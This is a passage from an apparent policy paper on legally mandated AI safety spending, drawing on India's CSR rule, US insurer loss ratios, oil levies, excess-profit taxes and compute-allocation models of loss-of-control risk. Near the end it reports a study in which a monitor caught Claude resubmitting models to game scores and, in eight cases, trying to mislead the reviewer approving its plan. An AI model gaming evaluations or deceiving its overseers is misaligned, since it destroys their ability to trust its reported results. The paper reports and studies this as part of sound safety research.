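| Other companies' use of the knowledge | Nothing | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

Almost three-quarters of the company's return is business that its competitors lost. The calculation is rough because it treats all companies as equal in size and equally connected to one another, and assumes that half of the loss in competitors' market value comes from lower output and half from lower prices. It would also be difficult to repeat for frontier developers, because their technology and products are so similar that the helpful and harmful effects of their research would be hard to tell apart.

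Some companies pay for the knowledge they use, which narrows the gap between the private and social returns to research. In *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) collected data on technology deals between listed American companies. The gains from those deals came to about 10 percent of the companies' revenue, according to a summary from the University of Groningen. Studies that treat all shared knowledge as free therefore understate how profitable research is for the company that does it, and exaggerate the case for subsidies.

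In the AI example, suppose $1 billion of the $1.33 billion that the new model adds in four months is profit that competitors would otherwise have made. The companies together are then only $333 million better off, which is less than the $1 billion the research cost. Society gains only if customers benefit enough to make up the difference. If the better model is worth $200 million a month more to them than the extra they pay, they gain $800 million over the four months, and the total gain just exceeds the research cost. When competitors catch up and prices fall, the developer's extra profit disappears but customers still have the better model at a lower price, so research that barely paid for the developer could still benefit society greatly.

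The research could also be wasteful. If five developers each spend $1 billion on the same improvement and reach it within weeks of one another, society has paid $5 billion for it. Mansfield's study allowed for this by subtracting what other firms had spent on the same innovation. It also added customers' savings and imitators' profits, and subtracted possible environmental costs. The median social return was about 56 percent, more than double the innovators' own return. A similar study of 20 innovations by Tewksbury and colleagues, which Hall and colleagues also cite, found returns of 99 percent for society and 27 percent for the innovator.

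Estimates for research in general are even higher. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports that £1 of research can produce £5 to £20 of social value, and that non-defence public research has a gross social return of 140 to 210 percent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* concludes that high estimates for public research broadly agree with those for private research. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The ROI of R&D* (2026) describes estimates that vary wildly with the method and data. Most economists who study the question would still agree that society gains more from research than the company that does it.

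That conclusion does not automatically apply to frontier AI, because the formula behind the 57.7 percent counts only output. If a model raises its customers' output and also makes cyberattacks easier, the formula counts all of the extra output but counts the attacks only if they reduce another company's output in the data. It also leaves out any small chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. The high average return is therefore a poor argument against a rule that moves money from capability research to safety research.

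### What safety research earns

Safety research can earn money by helping to sell a model. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a method that makes its model's medical advice more reliable, and this brings in hospital contracts worth $240 million a year in gross profit. If competitors take four months to copy the method, it earns $80 million and the developer loses $20 million. If they take six months, the developer gains $20 million. Faster copying reduces the developer's return but lets more patients benefit.

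Developers can estimate this kind of return better than most, because they can run an experiment. A developer could offer some hospitals the more reliable version and others the ordinary one, then compare how many renew their contracts. It would not have to guess what the old model would have earned, since some of the hospitals would still be using it. (Nobody should run the same experiment with a safeguard against biological weapons.)

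Avoided losses are nearly as easy to estimate when accidents are common. If AI agents cause 30 outages a year that cost $10 million each, and a new monitoring tool cuts the number to 20, the tool saves $100 million a year. The developer should compare teams that use the tool with teams that don't, because a new model released at the same time might cause fewer outages anyway. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face are too rare for this kind of comparison. The developer could add up what one incident cost it in lost customers and staff time, but would have to guess how many such incidents a safety project had prevented.

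The guess is much less reliable for catastrophes. Economists have valued research that prevents harm before. Hall and colleagues cite Burton Weisbrod's 1971 estimate that polio research returned about 12 percent, counting the deaths, illness and treatment it avoided. Weisbrod could use the number of people who caught polio before the vaccine, but there is no such number for catastrophes caused by AI. If five developers each had a 26 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in two years. So nobody could tell from two years without a catastrophe whether a project had cut the yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

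The other methods would also miss most of the benefit. In the earlier example, a safety measure that cost $1 billion was worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to a developer worth $1 trillion. If the developer licensed the measure to four similar competitors, each would pay at most $100 million. Including its own saving, the developer would get at most $500 million, or half of what the measure cost. Even the developer's own $100 million benefit would be hard to detect in its share price, because it is only 0.01 percent of the company's value, and the shares could easily move 1 percent on an ordinary day.

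A statistical comparison of developers would need figures for their safety spending, which most don't publish, and it would measure the results in sales. Economists have had a similar problem measuring the returns to government research. Many of the studies that Hall and colleagues reviewed found lower returns to public research than to private research, and a few found that public research reduced output. This is partly because governments pay for work in areas such as defence and health, where the benefits hardly appear in measured output. A similar study that found a low return to safety research would be weak evidence that the research was useless.

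A law that favoured the safety research with the highest measured return would be risky. Training a model to follow instructions would show a very high return, while research into whether a model is deceiving its testers might appear to earn nothing. A developer that chose its projects by this measure would do the safety work it already had the most reason to do.

### Estimates that could support a legal duty

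None of these methods is accurate enough to set a charge on what a particular piece of capability research earned. In the with-and-without example, a developer facing a 50 percent charge would owe $167 million if its lead lasted four months and nothing if it lasted three, and it could cite a reputable estimate for either length. It could also lower the charge by forecasting that its old model would have earned more, and the government would have little evidence to contradict it. A charge on the whole company's profit above a benchmark also has problems, but it starts from audited figures.

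Royalty and profit-split methods have the strongest legal footing, since tax authorities and courts already use them. But they suit the narrower purpose of checking the prices that related companies charge each other. If a developer paid its parent company $3 billion a year to use a training method, and comparable licences cost between $500 million and $1 billion, a tax authority could reasonably reject the price without knowing what the method had earned.

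Statistical estimates can support a decision to subsidise research in general. The social return is higher than the private return in almost every study, so a legislature can be fairly confident that a gap exists, even though estimates of its size vary enormously. But it can't derive a percentage for safety spending from these estimates, because they measure the average return on all kinds of research, mostly at companies that have nothing to do with AI, and none separates out safety research.

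Estimates of what safety research earns commercially could help the government decide which developers get a tax credit. A developer applying for the credit could submit the forecast it had used to approve the project. If it had forecast that the project would pay for itself within a year, the government would have a good reason to refuse. Developers would soon learn to submit lower forecasts, so the government would have to compare earlier forecasts with actual sales and reduce later credits for companies that were always too pessimistic.

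Preventing harm is the benefit of safety research that matters most to the public, but nobody can estimate it well enough to enforce a legal duty based on it. A court could not decide whether a developer had kept funding safety research until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected harm, but it could decide whether the developer had spent 10 percent of its research budget or compute on work that met the law's definition of safety. A spending duty therefore has to be based on how much developers put into research, and lawmakers have to choose the percentage without a measured return to guide them.

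## What similar rules did in other industries

Legislators have set spending minimums before without knowing what the spending would achieve. India makes large companies spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes, and the United States makes health insurers spend at least 80 percent of premiums on care. Economists have studied closely how companies responded to both rules. Brazil's research levy on oil fields and the excess profits taxes of 1940 and 2022 are useful mainly as examples of how to define the amount that a levy or tax applies to.

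### India's 2 percent

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 covers any company with a yearly profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), or with sales or net worth above much higher thresholds. Each must spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on "corporate social responsibility", which can include schools, clinics, the environment, the arts or technology incubators. Spending a company would have made in the normal course of business does not count. The rule took effect in the fiscal year that ended in March 2015, and at first a company that fell short only had to explain why.

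Few companies had published their social spending before the law, which makes its effect hard to measure. The hundred largest were an exception, because India's securities regulator had made them report it a year earlier. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found usable figures for 55 of them:

| Spending before the law | Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
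|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13 billion rupees |

Total spending rose by about a sixth. But the ten generous companies, which had accounted for more than half of it, cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, offsetting two-fifths of what the other 45 added. The ten seem to have treated the legal minimum as all they needed to spend.

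Companies that spend unusually much one year often spend less the next, even without a law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this explanation by looking at companies that had spent between 1 and 2 percent. The typical company in the group had spent about 1 percent, so a drift back towards normal would have lowered these companies' spending. Instead, it rose by 0.4 percentage points. Spending was also widely scattered in 2014, and a year later there was a large spike at exactly 2 percent. The test is persuasive, but ten companies is a very small sample, and the law covered all the large companies, which left none for comparison.

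Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, a later study covering five years on each side of the law, also found that companies which had spent voluntarily cut back. Tantri (2023), *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, summarizes the research. Companies that had spent more than 2 percent of profit went from 10.8 percent to 3.6 percent, while the rest rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. But generous companies too small for the law to cover also cut their spending. Relative to them, the covered companies reduced theirs by about 30 percent of its earlier level, which is a better estimate of the law's effect.

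Both studies found that total spending rose. Tantri estimates the rise at 82 percent, though growing profits may explain some of it. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a brief on an earlier version of the same research, says the law reduced total spending, but the 33 percent fall it cites is for companies that had been generous before the law.

Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that these companies had been giving partly to stand out. If a good company gives 4 percent of its profit and a bad one gives nothing, customers can tell them apart. Once the law makes the bad company give 2 percent, the good one might have to give 8 percent to look as different as before, and it may decide that this costs too much. Consistent with this explanation, Tantri reports that the companies then raised their advertising by about 25 percent, which roughly matched what they had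 saved. He also mentions other reasons, such as the cost of complying and a shortage of good projects. Boards may also have treated 2 percent as a target simply because it was in the law.

Frontier developers also use safety to stand out, at least when they recruit. A developer known for caution could lose some of that advantage if every competitor could advertise that it met the legal standard for safety spending. Publishing the exact share each company spends on safety would preserve more of the difference between them than certifying that they complied.

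### What the Indian money bought

Shareholders expected to lose money from India's corporate social responsibility law. When the government announced a compulsory minimum for this spending in August 2010, companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6 to 3.3 percent of their value compared with companies just below it, according to Dharmapala and Khanna. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, put the average loss at 4.1 percent. Giving away 2 percent of future profits should reduce a company's value by about 2 percent, so investors apparently expected further costs. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute about 1 percentage point of the loss to paperwork and management time.

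*Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* found that the requirement helped makers of everyday consumer goods that had already given voluntarily, while companies that spent heavily on buildings and equipment did worse. Frontier developers look more like the second group. None of these estimates includes the value of the schools and clinics to the people who used them.

*Beyond disclosure*, a study of 238 companies in 32 countries, comes closer to measuring that benefit. It compares independent ratings of Indian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere, for four years before the law and four years after. The Indian companies' environmental and social ratings improved, for results as well as written policies. The improvement was much weaker where the money went to political causes or opaque family trusts.

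The law also requires a board committee to oversee the spending. *Beyond disclosure* checked whether independent directors made up most of the committee, whether one of them chaired it, and whether it included an expert. A third of the companies met at least two of these tests, and 43 percent met none. Ratings rose strongly only at companies with independent, expert committees. But companies chose their own committees, so those that took the law seriously may already have been better run. Even so, the result is a reason to care who at an AI developer decides how to spend the safety budget.

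Compliance is still incomplete after more than a decade. In fiscal 2025, 2,323 listed companies met at least one of the thresholds, 2,013 reported some spending and 1,364 spent 2 percent or more, according to The New Indian Express' *CSR spending surges 17.5% to Rs 22,563 crore in FY25* (2026). Among companies that reported spending, the share at or above 2 percent rose from 67 percent to 68 percent in a year. That is thin evidence for the view of analysts at Crisil, the ratings firm behind these figures, that companies are increasingly willing to exceed the minimum.

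Evidence from India gives little support to the common fear that companies will hold down their profits to stay below a threshold. Dharmapala and Khanna found slightly more companies just below the profit threshold than just above it, but the pattern was too noisy to show manipulation. The law averages profit over three years when it sets the amount due, which makes it less worthwhile to manipulate any one year. A charge that jumped by $200 million at a revenue threshold would give companies a much stronger incentive to stay below it than a charge of 2 percent of a small company's profit.

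India keeps changing what counts as corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending. Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes major CSR rule changes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government proposed adding mental health, clean energy and a state internship scheme. The same drafts would exclude one-off events, gifts to endowments, and donations of a company's own products except in a disaster, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s draft CSR rules would change what counts as company spending* (2026). Ministry guidance already covered some of these exclusions, which suggests that companies had been trying to count such spending.

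The ban on giveaways would also be useful in AI. Suppose a developer gives outside safety researchers free use of its models that would cost $100 million at list price, and spends $30 million providing it. If the law counts the list price, the developer gets credit for $70 million it never spent. The law should count the gift at what it cost the developer, even though the researchers may find it very useful.

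India is also loosening its checks. Under the November drafts, companies would no longer have to get independent assessments of what their social spending achieved. Since May 2026, they have been able to put up to 10 percent of that spending into securities issued by charities on a special exchange, and this money is exempt from such assessments, according to Mondaq's *Integrating The Social Stock Exchange Into India's CSR Framework*.

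### Health insurers and the 80 percent rule

The American rule for health insurers is the closest existing match to a law that combines all three duties. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent if it insures large employers. It must report that share for each state and type of customer. If it falls short, it must refund the difference, so an insurer with an 80 percent minimum that collects $100 and spends $79 on care owes its customers $1. Insurers refunded more than $1 billion for 2011, the first year, and another $1.8 billion for 2012 through 2015.

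Congress wanted cheaper insurance, but the rule also weakened insurers' reasons to control costs. Take an insurer that collects $100 from a customer, pays $72 in claims and spends $15 on running the business, including haggling with hospitals. It used to keep $13. Under the rule it has two main ways to comply:

| | Refund the difference | Let claims rise |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $100 | $100 |
| Claims | $72 | $80 |
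| Running costs | $15 | $13 |
| Refund | $8 | Nothing |
| Profit | $5 | $7 |

The insurer does better if it spends $2 less on haggling and lets the hospitals charge more. Its customers pay the same premium and lose the refund.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested whether this happened, using insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had averaged less than the required ratio in the five years before the rule with insurers that had already met it. Among insurers selling to individuals, the first group had been about 8 percentage points short on average, and the rule raised their ratios by 7.3 points. Nearly all of the increase came from higher claims, which rose about 7 percent more per customer than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict. That gap reached 11 percent by 2013. Premiums may have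 dipped in the first year but were no lower by the third. For group insurance, the estimated rise in claims was 2 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

Claims may have risen because insurers bargained less or because they started to cover more treatment. The data cannot separate the two, so the increase is not necessarily waste. Cicala and colleagues think it unlikely that insurers just attracted sicker customers, because even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, new customers would have had to be 42 percent more expensive than existing ones to explain the rise. They decline to say whether the rule made Americans better or worse off.

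The agency that runs the programme considers it a success, citing the refunds and the higher ratios. It estimates savings by calculating what premiums would have been if insurers had kept their old ratios with today's claims. For the insurer in the table, claims of $80 at the old ratio of 72 percent give a premium of $111, so the agency would report a saving of $11 even though the customer still pays $100, as before. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by reporting higher safety spending as greater safety.

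Insurers could also have met the target by relabelling office expenses as quality improvement. They are allowed to count programmes that prevent medical errors or keep patients from returning to hospital, and these can be hard to distinguish from ordinary administration. Cicala and colleagues found signs that affected insurers reported more quality spending and less administration after the rule, but quality spending was only about 1 percent of premiums, so relabelling could not have closed an average gap of 8 points without being noticed. All the permitted adjustments together raised the ratio by only 2 points more at insurers that would have owed a refund than at the rest, though 2 points is $20 million for an insurer with $1 billion of premiums.

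An AI developer would have far more room than an insurer to decide what counts. An insurer mostly counts bills from hospitals and doctors for treating particular patients, whereas most safety research happens inside the company that reports it. The doubtful categories made up a quarter of the $10 billion research budget in the earlier example.

Unlike India's generous companies, insurers that already exceeded the minimum hardly changed their ratios. They probably had little choice, since their contracts oblige them to pay claims when customers fall ill, whereas a company that funds a school can stop. Safety work includes both kinds of spending. A developer will keep training its models to follow instructions whatever the legal minimum, because customers insist on it. Research into whether a model is deceiving its testers is much easier to cut, so developers that exceed a legal minimum are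 most likely to cut back there.

Before 2011, 29 states set minimums for the share of premiums that health insurers had to spend on medical care, but these had little effect. Half were at or below 65 percent. Even in states where the minimum for insurers selling to individuals was 75 percent or more, over 40 percent of customers in 2010 had plans that missed the target. Regulators had approved premiums based on forecast costs and did not later check actual spending. An AI law that accepted a developer's safety budget at the start of the year without checking what it spent would have the same weakness.

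### Brazil's oil fields

Brazil's oil contracts require companies that operate highly productive fields to spend 1 percent of the gross revenue from those fields on research and development. Under the concession contracts, at least half of that has to go to universities and research institutes that the oil regulator has approved.

Gross revenue is hard to dispute, because it is the amount of oil sold multiplied by its price. A field that sells $10 billion of oil owes $100 million of research whether the oil cost $3 billion or $9 billion to produce. The company can't reduce what it owes by overpaying a supplier or moving engineers to another department. But if the oil price halves, so does the research budget, even though laboratories may have hired people for five-year projects. An AI developer's revenue is growing rather than fluctuating, but a price war could cut its safety budget in the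 same way.

The outside share would work well for AI. An independent laboratory has no product to improve, so a developer that had to send half of the money to one would find it harder to pass off commercial work as safety research. In the earlier example, the 10 percent minimum was $2.5 billion for the developer with a $25 billion research budget, so the outside share would be $1.25 billion a year. Universities could not quickly put that much money to good use. They would also need access to the developer's models, whereas in oil research a university can study rock or steel without the oil company's most valuable secrets.

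Brazil's duty also differs from an AI safety minimum in its purpose. It funds research in general, most of which the oil industry can use, so companies have a commercial reason to choose good projects. They often lack that reason when choosing safety research.

### Taxes on excess profits

The American excess profits tax of 1940 let each company choose between two benchmarks. It could exempt 95 percent of its average profit from 1936 to 1939, or 8 percent of its invested capital. The choice protected companies for which one of the tests would have been unfair:

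| | Established company | Company with a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit before the war | $10 million | $1 million |
| Invested capital | $50 million | $100 million |
| Exempt under the past-profit test | $9.5 million | $950,000 |
| Exempt under the capital test | $4 million | $8 million |
| Excess if it now earns $20 million | $10.5 million | $12 million |

With only the past-profit test, the second company's excess would have been about $19 million. A frontier developer with a history of losses is in the same position and would choose the capital test. But letting companies choose costs the government money, because each one picks the test that gives it the lower tax. An established company with large past profits could keep earning that much free of the tax, even if those profits had come from a monopoly.

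In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, the European Union told member states to take at least 33 percent of the profits that oil, gas, coal and refining companies made above 120 percent of their 2018 to 2021 average. A company that had averaged €1 billion and then earned €3 billion would owe at least €594 million, which is 33 percent of the €1.8 billion above the threshold.

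The average included 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil. Suppose the company had earned €2 billion in each of the other three years and lost €2 billion in 2020. Its average would be €1 billion. Without 2020, the average would be €2 billion and the charge €198 million, a third of what it owed. If a company's average was negative, the regulation set it at zero, so all the company's profit counted as excess, as Anthropic's second-quarter profit did in the earlier comparison of benchmarks.

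Both taxes applied to profit after costs, which gave companies a reason to spend more. By 1942 the American rate had reached 90 percent, so a company that spent another $1 million on advertising gave up only $100,000 of after-tax profit, and the government lost $900,000 in tax. At the European rate of 33 percent, spending another €1 million would cost the owners €670,000, before other taxes, which gives them much more reason to limit spending.

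A frontier developer would be tempted to spend more on capability research. Under a 90 percent charge on excess profit, it could add $1 billion of research and its owners would bear only $100 million of the cost. A tax meant to restrain AI companies would then fund most of the added research. Lawmakers could keep the rate low, or disallow deductions for capability research above an earlier year's level, though they would again have to define capability research.

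The effect on investment depends heavily on timing. The European charge applied to profits from 2022, when much of the year was already over, so it came too late to affect investments such as oil fields finished years before. But investors in the next oil field or AI model will allow for the possibility that a government does it again, and a promise that the charge is temporary may not reassure them. Announcing the benchmark before the profits arrive avoids the surprise but gives companies time to rearrange their accounts.

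### Setting a minimum that doesn't lower spending

India's experience suggests that a low minimum could be worse than none. Suppose five developers each have a research budget of $10 billion. One spends 15 percent of it on safety and the others spend 4 percent, for a total of $3.1 billion. In India, the generous companies went about 70 percent of the way down to the minimum in the first year, and the others closed nearly 60 percent of the gap from below. If the five developers did the same, the total would change like this:

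| Minimum | If only the low spenders move, all the way | If all respond as the Indian companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 10% | $5.5 billion | $4.1 billion |

The 5 percent minimum reduces safety spending by half a billion dollars. India's rule was also weakly enforced, so a stricter law might bring the low spenders up to the minimum, but at 5 percent that would add less than $200 million. The result depends on the starting shares, which are invented, and legislators don't know the real ones. Requiring disclosure before imposing a minimum would reveal them, as happened by accident with India's largest companies.

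A law could also forbid each developer to let the share it spends on safety fall below its own earlier level. That would stop the cut, but it would favor developers that had waited over those that had done the most. A developer that expected the law would keep its safety spending low until the baseline year had passed. Lawmakers could prevent this by choosing a year that ended before the bill appeared, if records for that year exist.

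India's 10 percent limit on spending through its charity exchange could be a model for handling doubtful categories. A law could count spending on protection against theft toward at most a tenth of the required amount, without deciding whether it is safety work. A developer required to spend $1 billion could then count at most $100 million of its security spending. People would still argue over what counts as safety work, but with much less money at stake. Becker's bill could do the same for misuse filters and instruction training.

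Refunds raise a different problem, because the size of a shortfall depends on the sum from which the law calculates the percentage. An insurer can't easily hide its premiums, because customers pay them. Revenue is therefore a more reliable base for a refund than a research budget, which a developer can shrink through the relabelling described earlier. A developer with a $10 billion research budget that spends $900 million on safety is $100 million short of a 10 percent minimum. It can spend the $100 million, or it can reclassify $1 billion of research as product development, which makes $900 million exactly 10 percent of the remaining budget. An auditor who checked only the safety projects would miss this change.

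Refunding the shortfall to customers, as insurers do, would also make little sense for AI, because it would make the models slightly cheaper and leave the safety work undone. The money should go to independent safety researchers instead. A developer that would rather keep control of its $100 million would then have a reason to spend it on its own safety work, though it might still choose a project of little use.

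## Whether more safety money lowers risk, and who pays for it

The Indian and American rules made companies spend more, but whether the money did any good was much harder to tell. A minimum for AI safety spending lowers risk only if developers can turn the extra money into useful research, and that research has to use computing power that would otherwise go to customers or capability research. A duty to give up profit might also change how hard developers race each other.

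### People, chips and automated researchers

Suppose a law doubles a developer's safety budget within a year, but the developer can find only 20 percent more qualified researchers. Much of the money will go to higher salaries as developers hire researchers from one another, which adds few overall. Spending the rest on chips helps until the researchers run out of experiments worth running.

AI systems might ease the shortage by doing some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, say that the time of human researchers still limits progress on known faults. Somebody has to propose a fix, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could do this work. (Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.)

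The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel on a small model that anyone can download. Each copy read the existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five public tests. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The copies shared their results but could not see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers. A method did not count if it made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

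The best-scoring method for each fault also improved the model on an extra test hidden from the copies. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting Claude from a human idea made no difference.

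Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Claude. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But Claude was also very cheap. Five copies working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips used to train the model, while one person cost $1,200 for eight hours.

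Work that cheap hardly needs a legal minimum on spending. A thousand such runs would cost less than $1 million, but the developer with the $10 billion research budget had to find another $500 million of safety work to reach 10 percent. Good tests are the scarce resource here, because Claude had nothing to improve without one. Some faults have no test yet, either because they are new or because they were harmless in weaker models. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so a single experiment could take far longer than 30 minutes. Research on those faults could use a great deal of money.

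In a trial closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The fixed version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only the same ten faults, so the fixed version may have been much less safe than the released one in other ways.

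A monitor also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually Claude resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best. They warn that their AI researchers were not trying very hard to escape detection.

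### Research that is convincing and wrong

Safety research includes fixing faults that tests can measure, but also judging what the tests imply about a model's behaviour in the world and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough to release it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could get these judgments badly wrong even if the AI systems doing it are not deliberately deceptive. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, so an AI system that learns from their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

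Adding up the evidence from safety studies is especially difficult because their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion. If the same AI system did all ten studies and has one blind spot, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The developer would then have paid for ten studies but got only as much protection as one provides. The extra spending could increase the risk by making the developer confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

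Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, do not estimate how often this would happen, and they accept that human research contains similar errors. Their argument is compatible with the Claude experiment, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that tests could measure. The argument suggests that a developer should spend part of any new safety money on checks by people and AI systems that don't share the first team's assumptions. Those checks need experienced people, who are harder to add than anything else in the budget.

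### Safety work that speeds up capability

Safety research can also speed up the development of dangerous abilities. A model that reliably does what its user asks can work alone for longer, so a method for making models obedient also makes them better at research or hacking. Solving a safety problem may let a developer release a model it had been holding back and start on the next one sooner.

Tools built for safety research can spill over into capability research too. Little in the Claude experiment depends on the tests being about safety, so replacing the deception tests with programming tests would produce an automated capability researcher. It might well work better, because programming ability is easier to measure than honesty. Chen and colleagues worry that automated safety research will improve more slowly than capability research for this reason. If automation made safety research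 three times as productive and capability research ten times as productive, spending a constant 10 percent on safety would buy less protection relative to the new risks.

Safety work with a spillover can still be worth doing. A method that removes half the danger and brings the next model forward by a week is probably worthwhile, but one that removes very little danger and brings it forward by three months may not be.

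### Taking compute from customers or from research

Gan built a model to find out whether compute for more safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers. In it, a single developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Over 18 months, the developer's AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, while the developer's compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe being modeled is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

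Some of the risk builds up with every month that a dangerous model exists, and the rest comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the developer gets there. Safety research reduces both kinds. A month of it at the original 5 percent share of compute cuts all later risk by about 8 percent. More compute brings diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

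If the compute for safety work is taken from customers, every new capability still arrives on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each dangerous capability arrives, but the developer also spends longer with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for better ones.

Gan mostly studies rules under which customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, this raises safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent and lowers theirs to 35.2 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value because, in the model, the last chips are less useful than the first. A better rule imposes the same total loss on customers but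 puts more of the safety compute early, starting with more than a third of all compute in safety and returning to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level.

| Rule, with customers paying | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% | Assumed risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Constant 14.8% for safety | 58% | 16% | 6% |
| Most safety work done early | 51% | 14% | 5% |

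These results describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent from a group of forecasters who were asked about AI takeover by 2100. The model also cannot show that safety research works, because Gan assumes that it does. He set the research's effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause cut the risk only to 50 percent, the early rule would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51.

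The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

The case for acting early also has a practical weakness. A developer would have to increase safety's share of compute about sevenfold at once, and the model does not account for a shortage of researchers that could slow this down. Part of the advantage of acting early also comes from the model's assumption that progress in safety research depends on safety's share of the chips, not the number. A third of the chips is a small number early on, so customers lose little, yet in the model safety research progresses as much as it would with a third of a much larger stock.

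### Who should give up the compute

Once the 18 months are over, the developer no longer needs its capability research, which frees half of its compute. Customers lose a lot from any delay in finishing if they can use those chips, and much less if they can't, for example because the developer built the data centres for training. The next table compares moving the same small amount of compute into safety from each source, with the figures for customers set to 100.

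| Source of the compute | Risk removed | Service lost | Risk removed for the same loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 125 | 94 | 133 |

Slowing research removes more risk in both cases, but it is good value only in the second. The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that share of all compute after the 18 months, taking compute for safety from them costs less than taking it from capability research. Below that share, taking it from research costs less. A break-even point above 100 percent means that research is always the cheaper source.

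Gan changed the assumptions one at a time to see what moves this threshold:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as effective | 38.2% |
| Customers give up 34.5% of their service | 106.5% |
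| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| The starting risk is 25% | 63.5% |

A large research share raises the threshold because taking a few chips from a very large research programme hardly delays it. If most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, extra chips add little safety, while slower progress gives that learning more time. The threshold also rises as customers give up more chips, because each further chip is worth more to them. It depends even more on how customers value service, and can exceed 200 percent if that value levels off faster than in the baseline.

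Research becomes the cheaper source in every case once it uses more than about 64 percent of compute. Anthropic may have passed that level in the first half of 2026, when at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The same calculation gives 62 percent for 2025, so whether Anthropic is above that level could change from year to year.

At this level of sacrifice, the timing of the safety work matters more than the source of the compute. Doing the work early lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points compared with giving it a constant share of compute. Letting the early rule also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than 1 more point. The source matters much more if customers give up 69 percent of their service. In that case, the best rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent risk, while one that can also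 slow capability research leaves a risk of between 14.5 and 21 percent.

A developer could meet a minimum safety share of research compute by taking compute from either capability research or customers. In the starting allocation, safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9 percent. To reach a 20 percent minimum, the developer could move 6 points to safety from capability research, or 7.5 points from customers. It would probably choose whichever hurt its business less. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would rule out taking the points from them if it were high enough.

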